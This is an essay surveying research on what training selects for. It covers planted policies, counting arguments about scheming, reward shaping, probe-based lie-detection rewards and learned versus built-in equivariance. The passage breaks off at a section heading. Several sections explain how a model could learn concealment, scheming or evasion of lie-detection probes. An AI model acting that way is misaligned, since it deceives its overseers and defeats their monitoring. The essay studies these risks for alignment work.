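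The pattern held in several variations. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other. Another version removed the labels and had the characters specialise in two different question sets. Training on one set still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. The effect also appeared without names. The researchers taught a newer Gemma model to answer label A when reasoning in English and label B when reasoning in Chinese, then rewarded correct answers under label B. The share of label A questions on which it reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

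Another experiment is relevant to the proposal to keep adding training cases until few gaps remain. Three planted policies answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, respectively, and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions shifted most of the weight to the 2025 policy, and then training on 2026 questions shifted it to the 2026 policy, so each round fixed only the year it covered. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

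In all these experiments the researchers planted the policies themselves, and in the last one they planted none that would answer in 2027. The results show that if a model already contains a policy that fails outside the training conditions, training can select it, but not how often ordinary pretraining creates such policies or how much weight it gives them. A defender of broad training could reasonably expect the policy that answers everywhere to start with far more weight in a normal model, in which case training would amplify the policy the developer wants.

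### Counting the possible motivations

One way to estimate the starting weights is to count the possible models of each kind that would get high reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs will fake good behaviour to gain power, describes an argument of this kind, based on how specific each model's goal has to be. A model that seeks reward must value reward, and a model with the intended goal must value something very close to what the developers reward. A schemer can value almost anything over the long term, whether paperclips, staples or happiness, because each gives it the same reason to perform well now. Many more schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high reward. On what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer.

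Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion as it stands, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any high-reward model. A town might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose Mexican. Selection can also overcome very large ratios. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the options, 100 steps would cancel the disparity. Carlsmith accepts a looser version of the argument, in which scheming has substantial probability because many routes lead to it, unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. Carlsmith's report puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and comes from standard training methods.

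Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would rule out successful learning, and Millidge gives much the same reply to a similar objection. The possible networks that memorize their training data and fail on everything else far outnumber those that fit the data and generalize, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility.

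Carlsmith welcomed the challenge but didn't think it refuted the looser argument. Someone who knew nothing about how neural networks behave would have been right to take the risk of memorization seriously. The discovery that networks generalize is evidence about their biases, but a critic still has to show that the same biases work against scheming.

The memorization example does defeat the strict argument, because a count of models has no predictive value unless we also specify how likely training is to reach each one.

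Networks generalize partly because gradient descent learns shared rules faster than arbitrary labels. When many examples follow one rule, they push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns the rule quickly. But it has to learn arbitrary labels one at a time, from a signal spread over many directions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a proof of this for simple linear networks, and adds that networks tend to learn structure shared by several tasks faster and more reliably. This is the kind of account of the prior that the counting arguments lack, though it concerns rules for sorting data and explains little about motives.

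*Inductive biases stick around* argues that such biases still matter as models and datasets grow, even though enough evidence outweighs almost any prior in Bayesian statistics. It cites double descent, in which a growing network's error on new data can rise until the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then fall again. Beyond that point every network fits the training data, so the further improvement has to come from which fit the learner's biases select.

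### More than a tie-breaker

Alex Turner rejects the order assumed so far, in which reward eliminates the unfit motivations and the learner's biases then choose among the rest. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move towards it. It doesn't give the robot the goal of getting reward, or a measure of how good a clean room is. The essay predicts that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner has since dropped one argument for this prediction, that an agent would form its main goals before it knew what reward was. That argument doesn't fit language models, which have already read about reward when reinforcement learning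 begins.

Turner's evidence that biases do more than break ties comes partly from a study of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) found that the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The choice depended on features such as how visually close the cheese was to the mouse and to the corner, as well as on path length. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour to reach the cheese, and in another it ignored cheese two squares away.

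Always going to the cheese would have earned full reward in training, but always going to the corner would not, because the cheese was often elsewhere in the region. Turner argues that if reward took strict priority, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Instead, it produced a mixture of tendencies that no single goal describes. A reply to Turner makes the same point using memorization. A model that stored the best response to every training case would score at least as well as one that followed any general rule, so training would select the memorizing model if reward took strict priority over biases.

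The mixture equations also show why reward need not have priority in a finite run. Suppose an honest policy earns a reward of 0.95, because graders sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood, and an approval-seeking policy earns 1. With only these two policies, the log ratio of their weights changes at the rate 2w₁w₂ × 0.05. Approval-seeking eventually takes over, but the time it takes to reach half the weight depends heavily on its starting weight. With a step size of 1, it takes about 130 steps from a starting weight of 10%, 1,080 from 1% and 10,100 from 0.1%. A run that stopped after 1,000 steps would leave honesty ahead in the last two cases, despite its lower reward. The behavioural selection model allows for this by treating fitness as one strong influence among several. A model may finish training without ever trying a shortcut that would have earned more reward.

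Supporters of this position sometimes compare training with bringing up children. Parents reward plenty of behaviour they wouldn't want taken to extremes in an adult, yet most children turn out well. On this account, the rewards work because parents understand children's inborn biases, and developers need a similar understanding of gradient descent. The obvious objection is that parents understand very little about those biases. Children also share their parents' genes and surroundings, and they absorb many values that nobody deliberately teaches. The comparison still holds in a weaker form, since a parent who sees a child scowl while agreeing to tidy a room can guess that the tidying will stop when the rewards do. Developers don't have the lifetime of familiarity with neural networks that parents have with people, but they have far more control over the rewards and the learning process.

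### A bias that researchers can measure

For simple features, researchers can measure a model's starting preferences and test whether they predict what it learns. They measure each feature's extractability, which is how easily a small classifier can detect the feature from the model's representations. A feature is more extractable when fewer bits are needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Lovering and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models fine-tuned on labelled examples tend to rely on the features that were easiest to extract after pretraining, even when those features predict the labels less well.

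Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, and a target feature in the prompt determined whether a positive or a negative continuation earned reward. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review". When the two features always occurred together in training, the model could earn the same reward by following either one, as in the earlier example of truths that please. On test prompts that contained only one of the two, the model earned more reward in tasks where the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature.

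The experiments also varied the share of training prompts that contained the spurious feature alone. Such prompts are direct evidence that the feature doesn't matter. In the task with the most extractable target, the model learned to ignore the spurious feature without any of these prompts. As targets became less extractable, the share needed rose to 1%, then 5%, and reached 50% in the hardest task. So training cases can overcome a bias, as supporters of broad training maintain, but the number needed depends on the bias.

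When the model learned to ignore the spurious feature, it did not always learn to use the right one. In most of the tasks, the extra prompts did not reliably teach it to respond to the target when it appeared alone. In the hardest task, heavy evidence against the spurious feature seems to have taught it to write negative continuations whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, and each task involved only one pair of features. A motive such as concern for the truth is much harder to isolate than a word or a number in a prompt, so the same measurement may be difficult to apply to motives.

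Extractability after pretraining depends on the weights as well as the architecture, so earlier training can change it. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights* (2025) tested how far such changes can go by using meta-learning on 430 models, across four common architectures and three kinds of task. Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks well. Good starting weights greatly reduced the performance differences between architectures, and in some cases eliminated them. A developer who dislikes a model's biases may therefore be able to change them without redesigning the network. However, every architecture failed badly on tasks far outside the range used to find the starting weights.

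## The case for acting on a model's internals directly

A developer may prefer to work on a model's internals if extra training cases can remove an unwanted feature without establishing the right one, and if good starting weights help only near the tasks used to find them. Some researchers build the desired property into the architecture, so that no setting of the weights can violate it. Others propose scoring the model's internal states during training as well as its outputs. Architecture can guarantee a property only if someone can write it down as a formula, which rules out honesty. Scoring internal states could in principle reach honesty, but a model may learn to score well without being honest.

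### Four copies of one filter

A convolutional network uses the same filter weights at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the pattern of filter outputs by the same amount. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended this weight sharing to rotations and reflections.

For example, a four-pixel image might have brightness values x = (5, 1, 0, 2), listed clockwise from the top left. A clockwise quarter-turn moves each value along one place, giving (2, 5, 1, 0). The network applies a filter with weights w = (1, −1, 2, 0), listed in the same order, and its three rotated copies, (0, 1, −1, 2), (2, 0, 1, −1) and (−1, 2, 0, 1). To get each filter's score, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the matching pixel and adds the results.

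| Image | Filter | Turned once | Turned twice | Turned three times | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 4 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| Quarter-turn | −1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Half-turn | 8 | −1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Three-quarter-turn | 5 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 8 |

Rotating the image shifts the four scores by one place, so the list of scores is equivariant. Taking the largest score, a step called pooling, discards their order and makes the result invariant.

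The same reasoning works for any image and any filter. Write r for a quarter-turn and sᵢ(x) = x · rⁱw for the score of the copy turned i times. Turning the image and the filter together only reorders the products in the sum, so

sᵢ(rx) = rx · rⁱw = x · rⁱ⁻¹w = sᵢ₋₁(x).

If f(x) is the largest of the four scores, then f(rx) = f(x), and repeating the step gives f(gx) = f(x) for each of the four rotations g. The equality holds for all values of x and w, so it holds for images unlike any in the training data and before training starts. Fine-tuning on upright images alone can't undo it, because the four copies share one set of weights and every setting of those weights gives an invariant network. In Lehman and Stanley's hand-built network, the symmetry instead depended on the values of the weights, and one large change of slope was enough to damage it.

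Deeper networks postpone the pooling because, as Cohen and Welling explain, a network can't detect whether features are in the right arrangement once the features are invariant. A network that pooled immediately could detect an eye and a mouth but not whether they were turned the same way. The network in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) therefore keeps its feature channels in groups of four, one for each rotation, and pools them only in the final layer. The guarantee is exact for quarter-turns, which map a square grid onto itself. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) notes that for shifts it is only approximate in ordinary convolutional networks, because images have edges.

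The averaged predictor described earlier is also exactly invariant, whatever network it starts from, but *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that the averaging becomes intractable for large groups, such as the reorderings of a graph's nodes. A graph with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) describes a method that needs less computation because it averages over a small set of transformations that depends on the input. For the four-pixel image, a developer could turn the picture until its brightest pixel is at the top left and then run the network once. All four rotations end up as the same picture, so they get the same output. If two pixels tie for brightest, the developer averages the outputs for both versions. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*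 (2026) applies methods of this kind to models that have already been trained.

A network that is invariant to a transformation always gives the same answer for an input and its transformed version, but that answer can be wrong. Training also can't correct the errors caused by building in the wrong symmetry. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network that is invariant to half-turns can never tell those digits apart.

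### Properties without a formula

All these methods need a precise list of transformations, which are rules for altering any given input. To train a chatbot not to flatter, the rule would have to change whether the user would like an answer without changing anything relevant to whether the answer is true. A programmer can easily write a rule that deletes one fixed phrase, such as "I think the answer is 5". But users also reveal what they hope to hear through their job, their tone or a story they told ten messages earlier. Some of those details should affect the answer, since a doctor and a child may need different explanations.

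A rule that makes a model act the same when unobserved would be at least as hard to write. The rule would have to turn any test into the matching real situation, and almost anything in a test can reveal that it is a test, including an odd file name or a temptation that is too convenient. Nobody has written such a rule for either property.

A developer could instead have a second model rewrite every prompt in neutral terms, much as frame averaging turns a picture upright. The chatbot would then treat any two prompts the same way if they had the same rewrite. But the second model learned to rewrite from examples, so the guarantee would hold for new prompts only where that model still gives equivalent prompts the same rewrite.

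### Lying and being caught lying

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world will eventually produce scheming, which here means acting cooperative while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. Byrnes calls these rewards behaviourist, and almost all rewards in use qualify. Rewards from networks trained on human comparisons are included because these networks take only the text of an answer as input.

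A learner comes to avoid lying only by sometimes lying and losing reward for it. No grader catches every lie, so some lies earn reward. Every penalty for lying also penalizes getting caught, so penalties can't teach the learner to prefer honesty to concealment, and each undetected lie teaches it to prefer concealment. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. Byrnes expects the motive to conceal to become dominant over time, and to generalize from trivial omissions to acts such as the model secretly copying itself onto the internet.

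Harsher penalties don't solve the problem, because lying still has the higher expected reward when detection is unlikely enough. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth and a detected lie earns P less. If the learner expects detection with probability q, lying has the higher expected reward when (1 − q) − qP > 0, which means q < 1/(1 + P). That threshold is about 9% with P = 10 and about 0.1% with P = 1,000. The larger penalty makes the learner more cautious, but its reason for telling the truth is still to avoid being penalized.

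In the argument from inductive bias, the competing motives usually earned equal reward, and a preference for simplicity might decide between them. Here concealment earns more reward than honesty, so Byrnes doesn't expect that preference to make a model honest. Existing algorithms readily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, a game-playing system can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

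Developers could set traps, in which the model seems to have an unobserved chance to misbehave, and penalize it when it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doesn't think they change the model's goals. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught several times learns which escapes fail, but will still walk out if a riot leaves the gates open and the guards gone. Regret-based training in the cheese maze avoided this problem because the reward was correct in every level, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns cases where the learner has fooled the grader into giving the wrong reward.

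A commenter on the post argued that graders needn't be perfect, only good enough that the learner can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes then revised the post to grant that capable AI assistants might stop a learner from drifting too far towards extreme behaviour. He still expects that occasional undetected violations will teach the learner to want whatever it can get away with. This is the weakest step in the argument. If undetected lies are rare, this motive earns only slightly more reward than honesty does, and if it also starts out rare, such a small difference can take thousands of training steps to matter.

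### Why the argument begins with brain-like learners

Byrnes applies the argument first to "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet. Such a system would learn a model of the world, learn from past rewards to judge how good a plan is, and use both to choose what to do. It could plan a deception it had never tried and succeed at the first attempt. Its goals would come almost entirely from the reward.

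Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning from human ratings, and deliberately keep the resulting changes small. Byrnes applies the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and wrote in 2025 that this was not yet the case. The argument is much weaker when competence comes mostly from pretraining, because honest habits may start out much stronger than habits of concealment.

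Byrnes expects the balance to shift as developers do more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, because this gradually weakens pretraining's good influence. Models trained this way have already lied and cheated, though in obvious ways that developers can penalize.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A non-behaviourist reward depends partly on what happens inside the learner. *Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, uses human compassion as an example. Suppose an all-powerful being offers someone a cup of bubble tea for their spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would refuse, explaining that just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. Secrecy doesn't remove that penalty, whereas an AI that loses reward only when caught faces no penalty for harm it can hide.

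Byrnes also proposes a reason why people don't become less compassionate when they get away with things. The brain learns to detect other people when they are physically present and stops updating the detector when they are absent. The detector still responds to thoughts about absent people, so we continue to care about them.

For an AI, the reward could come from a probe, a small classifier that detects lying, for example, from the model's activations. Another commenter objected that a learner could cheat this kind of reward too, by faking the activations associated with sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and conceded that the pessimistic argument applies equally to some non-behaviourist rewards, such as a reward for curiosity.

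*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) goes further, though Byrnes accepts in it that straightforward training of language models against lie-detection probes is almost certainly a very bad idea. The training adjusts the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads, so it can lower the probe's score by moving the evidence of lying to where the probe can't detect it. The model would still lie, and developers could no longer rely on the probe to catch it.

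An earlier post by Byrnes, *Reward Is Not Enough*, illustrates the problem with the example of a camper called Ned, who wakes to find a huge spider running towards him. If a single signal adjusted Ned's whole brain to make this experience less likely, he might learn not to camp there. He might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or lose the ability to recognise spiders.

Byrnes's remedy is to train beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors would train the beliefs, reward would train the desires, and the probe would monitor only the beliefs. Reward could then change what the learner wants without directly changing how it represents a lie. Language models don't have this separation. A week after publishing the proposal, Byrnes added that it could still fail, because reward would reinforce any deceptive plan the learner happened on that didn't trigger the probe.

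Researchers have also tried to protect the probe by running it on a frozen copy of the original model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to reconsider factual claims that a probe had flagged as probably false. The model could maintain, retract or correct each claim. The frozen copy then processed the response, and probes on its activations supplied the main part of the reward. Scoring responses this way cost about 1% of the estimated price of having a larger model check the claims by web search.

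The complete system, which also used probes after training, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model alone. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced errors just by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on its own activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that training hadn't taught it to evade them, though Prasad and colleagues warn that further optimization might.

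Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector on the original model's activations to help label training examples. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others learned to lie without being detected. A more accurate detector favoured honesty, as supporters of behavioural training would hope. Less exploration during training and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also favoured honesty, so the outcome depended on the starting model and the learning procedure as well as the detector.

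Neither experiment scored the learner's own internal states during training. The frozen model's activations depend only on the text it processes, so the reward was a function of the learner's output. Both rewards were behaviourist by Byrnes's definition, though the grader had better information. Other methods act on the learner's own activations. For example, some consistency training matches activations across altered prompts, and developers can remove a persona direction (a direction in the activations that tracks the kind of character the model is voicing) during fine-tuning.

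### Four questions of fact

Supporters of broad training, of favourable inductive biases and of direct work on internals disagree about four matters that experiments can investigate.

1. Does an invariance that a model learns from data extend beyond that data? If it does, developers can get by with enough varied examples. If it doesn't, a built-in symmetry has an advantage that more examples may not supply.
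2. Does training on outputs change the internal states that produce them? Direct work on internals is most valuable if a model can stop showing a sensitivity and still keep it.
3. What selects among solutions that fit the training data equally well? The answer could be the architecture, the starting weights, regularization or chance, and developers control some of these more easily than others.
4. Does early training outlast later training? If it does, developers could establish honesty before reinforcement learning makes concealment profitable. If later rewards steadily dilute what came before, Byrnes's argument applies to language models with more force as developers add more reinforcement learning.

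## Do invariances learned from data match those built into a network?

Rotations and shifts are the easiest transformations to use when testing whether a learned invariance extends beyond its training data. Researchers can apply them exactly and use a second network with the symmetry built in as the benchmark for complete success. In these tests, learned invariance often comes close to built-in invariance on familiar inputs but tends to weaken on unfamiliar ones.

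### Measuring equivariance error

A tester could rotate an image by ten degrees and see how much a classifier's output changes, but the result would depend on the choice of ten degrees. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measured how fast the output starts to change as the rotation begins. If Rₜ is a rotation by angle t, the Lie derivative of a function f at input x is

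Lf(x) = d/dt f(Rₜx), evaluated at t = 0.

When the output ought to rotate with the input, the tester turns it back before comparing.

Suppose a model computes f(a, b) = a² + 2b² from a point's two coordinates. As the point begins to rotate about the origin, a changes at the rate −b and b at the rate a, so f changes at the rate 2a(−b) + 4b(a) = 2ab. For a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, the same calculation gives zero at every point because rotation doesn't change that distance.

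The local equivariance error is the square of the Lie derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. For a² + 2b², it is 0.5 if the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. If all the data lie on the axes, it is 0, even though a quarter-turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) doubles the output. A derivative of zero at every possible input would rule out such a change, but a tester can only check a sample of inputs.

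The Lie derivative of a whole network is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error that the layer introduces, multiplied by the effect of the later layers on it. Gruver and colleagues used this to trace the error to its sources and found that much of it came from aliasing, which occurs when a layer produces detail too fine for its grid of pixels. For example, on a grid only ten points wide, a pattern with seven cycles across the image looks the same as one with three. When the scene moves slightly to the right, the apparent pattern moves more than twice as far to the left. Common layers cause aliasing in both convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network's built-in symmetry therefore holds at best for shifts by whole pixels.

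### What 410 image classifiers showed in 2022

Much of the early success of convolutional networks came from that built-in symmetry. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, have no comparable guarantee. Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in 410 trained classifiers, including both kinds, and found less of it in the more accurate ones. Among models of similar accuracy, the convolutional networks had no significant advantage, even for shifts. Bouchacourt and colleagues had already concluded in 2021, from one network of each kind, that data and augmentation mattered more than architecture.

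Engineers had tried to fix the convolutional design with Blur-Pool, a filter that smooths the activations before a layer shrinks them. It reduced the error of a standard network, but increasing the size of the model or dataset, or using newer training methods, generally reduced it more. For one closely related network, though, changes to the training recipe only about matched the filter. Some of the helpful changes, such as training on blends of two pictures, had no obvious connection to shifts.

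Learned equivariance also did well at recognising handwritten digits at any angle, a task where rotation clearly matters. A transformer pretrained at large scale on other images and then fine-tuned had an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks with rotation built in.

The models' equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas. This gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. An average can also hide much larger failures. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2019 that carefully chosen rotations and shifts could hurt a classifier's performance as much as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it.

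These results show that an approximate built-in symmetry gives little advantage once training has finished. They are weaker evidence about exact symmetry, which the convolutional networks didn't have. The classifiers differed in data, size and training recipe as well as architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

### Equal data and equal compute

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way.

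One network was a standard transformer and the other had this symmetry built in. Both ignored the order in which they received the pieces of each object's surface and moved every object as a rigid whole, so even the standard transformer had some structure built in.

The first set of experiments fixed the training compute at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct data from about 2 million to 200 billion tokens, where each token describes one face of an object's surface. With little data, the equivariant network did far better than the standard one. Randomly transforming the scenes during training closed this gap if training repeated the data thousands of times. When training used each scene only once, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept a lead.

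The second set gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the compute, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. At every budget the equivariant network's loss was lower, by a factor of roughly two. The best achievable losses followed the curves

standard: 1.03/C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236.

The advantage is substantial, since halving the loss on the first curve takes about 13 times as much compute. The ratio between the curves falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and if the trend continued, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. But the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap, so the data are also consistent with a ratio that never shrinks. The largest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times more than the largest run in the study.

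The best use of extra compute differed too. The curves imply that, with ten times the compute, the standard network should be twice as large and trained on five times as many tokens, while the equivariant network should be nearly five times larger and trained on twice as many.

These budgets count idealized operations, and two models with the same count could differ in actual training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its 13-fold saving could disappear in practice. The study also covers only one task. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architecture and relied on augmentation instead.

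Newer methods have made networks with built-in symmetry faster to run. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) gives each atom in a molecule its own coordinate axes, which turn when the molecule turns. An ordinary network can then process each atom's features in those coordinates, as long as it converts each message from the sending atom's axes to the receiving atom's. The resulting models ran four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant network, but were less accurate on some molecular properties.

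With little data, the model trained with augmentation had a lower error than the equivariant models, but the equivariant models improved faster as the dataset grew. This partly contradicts the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce. Earlier work had found the same pattern with a different architecture and dataset. The amount of data at which built-in symmetry begins to help therefore depends on the task and the design.

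### Why an ensemble can succeed where its members fail

Gerken and Kessel prove that augmentation makes the average of very wide networks equivariant, even on unfamiliar inputs. Their proof also shows why this guarantee doesn't extend to a single network.

In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights in this sum depend on a kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Averaged over random initial weights, the network has no preferred orientation, so for a classifier made of fully connected layers, rotating both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged:

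Θ(gx, gx′) = Θ(x, x′).

Rotating x alone therefore has the same effect as rotating every training input in the opposite direction. If the training set already contains every rotation of every example, rotating them all only reorders the set. Each example keeps its label, so the sum stays the same. This holds even if x does not resemble the training data.

A single network's initial weights favour some orientations over others. Augmentation corrects this on the training examples but not necessarily on other inputs. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, where rotating the grid by a quarter-turn leaves the energy unchanged. They tested the networks on inputs far outside the training range. Across the four rotations, the prediction of a large ensemble varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy, while the predictions of its individual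 members varied by 82%.

Smaller ensembles of ordinary networks also gain from averaging. In one experiment, networks trained on clothing pictures in 16 orientations were tested on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 gave the same answer as for the upright digit in 15.2 of the 16 orientations, compared with 12.8 for a single network trained with augmentation. A network with built-in symmetry averaged 15.1, short of 16 because rotating a pixel grid by anything other than quarter-turns requires interpolation.

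For single networks, *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares the stationary points of the two strategies, which are the weights where the gradient is zero and training can stop. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and swapping its inputs should not change the output. Restricting the architecture would force w₁ = w₂, while augmentation would add a swapped copy of every example. If the two weights are equal, the augmented data give them equal gradients, so they stay equal. The two strategies therefore have the same stationary points among models with equal weights.

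The general theorem covers networks with many layers, provided the augmentation includes every transformation equally often and neither the loss nor the fixed nonlinear steps favour one orientation. The architecture must also be compatible with the symmetry, which it is if, for example, transforming any layer it allows gives another layer it allows. For quarter-turns, filters confined to a square or a symmetrical cross meet this condition, but filters confined to a lopsided shape don't.

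A restricted network and an augmented one can share stationary points but stop training at different ones. A symmetric solution can be stable for the restricted network and unstable for the augmented one, which can lower its loss further by moving to asymmetric weights, but the reverse can't happen. The theorem also applies only to weights that are already symmetric. Ordinary random weights are not, and the theorem doesn't show that augmented training will make them so.

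Experiments in the same paper show that the effect of the starting point depends on the network's design. The researchers trained 90 networks with rotation invariance imposed, then removed the constraint and continued training on augmented data. Networks with cross-shaped filters and a suitable parameterization of the weights stayed close to the symmetric solutions. Networks with other designs drifted away, even though they also started there and trained on augmented data.

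### The same answers from different internal states

Moskalev and colleagues use "genuine" only for the kind of invariance that weight sharing guarantees. Their network trained with data augmentation relied on different pixels at different angles, and the raw scores behind its classifications changed considerably with rotation, even though the predicted class usually didn't.

To see whether the difference mattered, they gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. Even slight blending quickly weakened the invariance learned from augmentation, while the weight-sharing network kept its invariance throughout. A developer who tested only on digits would have seen no sign of this in the accuracy figures.

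They then tried to make the learned invariance genuine by penalizing any difference between the raw scores for an image and its rotated version. This raised the similarity of the pixel maps from 0.17 to 0.95, and the invariance persisted after the blending. But accuracy on rotated digits fell from 94.0% to 87.9%. The same penalty for sideways shifts reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 93.1%.

The four-pixel image used earlier to explain weight sharing shows how such a penalty can discard useful information. A quarter-turn changes (5, 1, 0, 2) into (2, 5, 1, 0), and the difference between them is (3, −4, −1, 2). A linear network with weights w gives both images the same score only if the dot product of w and this difference is zero. Every such difference sums to zero, so given enough varied images, only four equal weights satisfy the penalty. The network can then respond only to total brightness.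 The weight-sharing network avoids this because it takes the largest of four filter scores, a nonlinear operation.

Deeper networks have more ways to satisfy the penalty, but Moskalev and colleagues found that their networks also became less sensitive to small input changes in general. They used five-layer networks trained on 10,000 images, and larger ones might lose less sensitivity.

Models of molecules show the same contrast between outputs and internal states at a larger scale. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, studied VoxMol, a convolutional network with 111 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that removes noise from three-dimensional pictures of molecules. They first showed that, for squared error, the average loss over rotated copies equals the error of the averaged prediction plus the variance among the predictions,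 which is the equivariance error. In the earlier example, where a model outputs 0.9 and 0.5 when the target is 1, the average loss of 0.13 is the sum of 0.09 from the error of the averaged prediction and 0.04 from the variance.

After training with random rotations, VoxMol's equivariance error was smaller than its ordinary reconstruction error, even when it trained on only 11,000 molecules, 1% of the dataset. An untrained copy wasn't equivariant, so the property depended on training. But VoxMol's internal code for a molecule changed considerably when the molecule was rotated, while an equivariant network's code stayed the same. Nowara and colleagues suggest that encoding the same molecule in many ways may explain why models like VoxMol need so many parameters. The equivariant network had only 0.5 million parameters, though each pass through the data still took 90 minutes, compared with two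 hours for VoxMol.

Equivariant reconstruction also didn't guarantee consistent results when the model generated new molecules. The researchers started generation from the same molecule in different orientations. With the full VoxMol, 72% of the generated molecules were stable from an unrotated start and 71% from rotated ones, compared with 53% and 49% for a version with 7 million parameters. The gap is small compared with the variation between starting molecules, but the smaller models also differed in how many distinct molecules they produced.

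Augmentation makes a network's internal states for an image and its transformed copy more alike, but not identical. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each layer for equivariance and invariance. The equivariance score measures how well a linear map can relate a layer's activations for an image to those for a transformed copy. The invariance score measures how similarly the layer organizes the information for both without such a map. In an 18-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, where 1 means complete agreement. It also raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. The test used only mild transformations, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, so even limited changes to an image left a considerable internal difference.

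### Two reward models that differ only in their output

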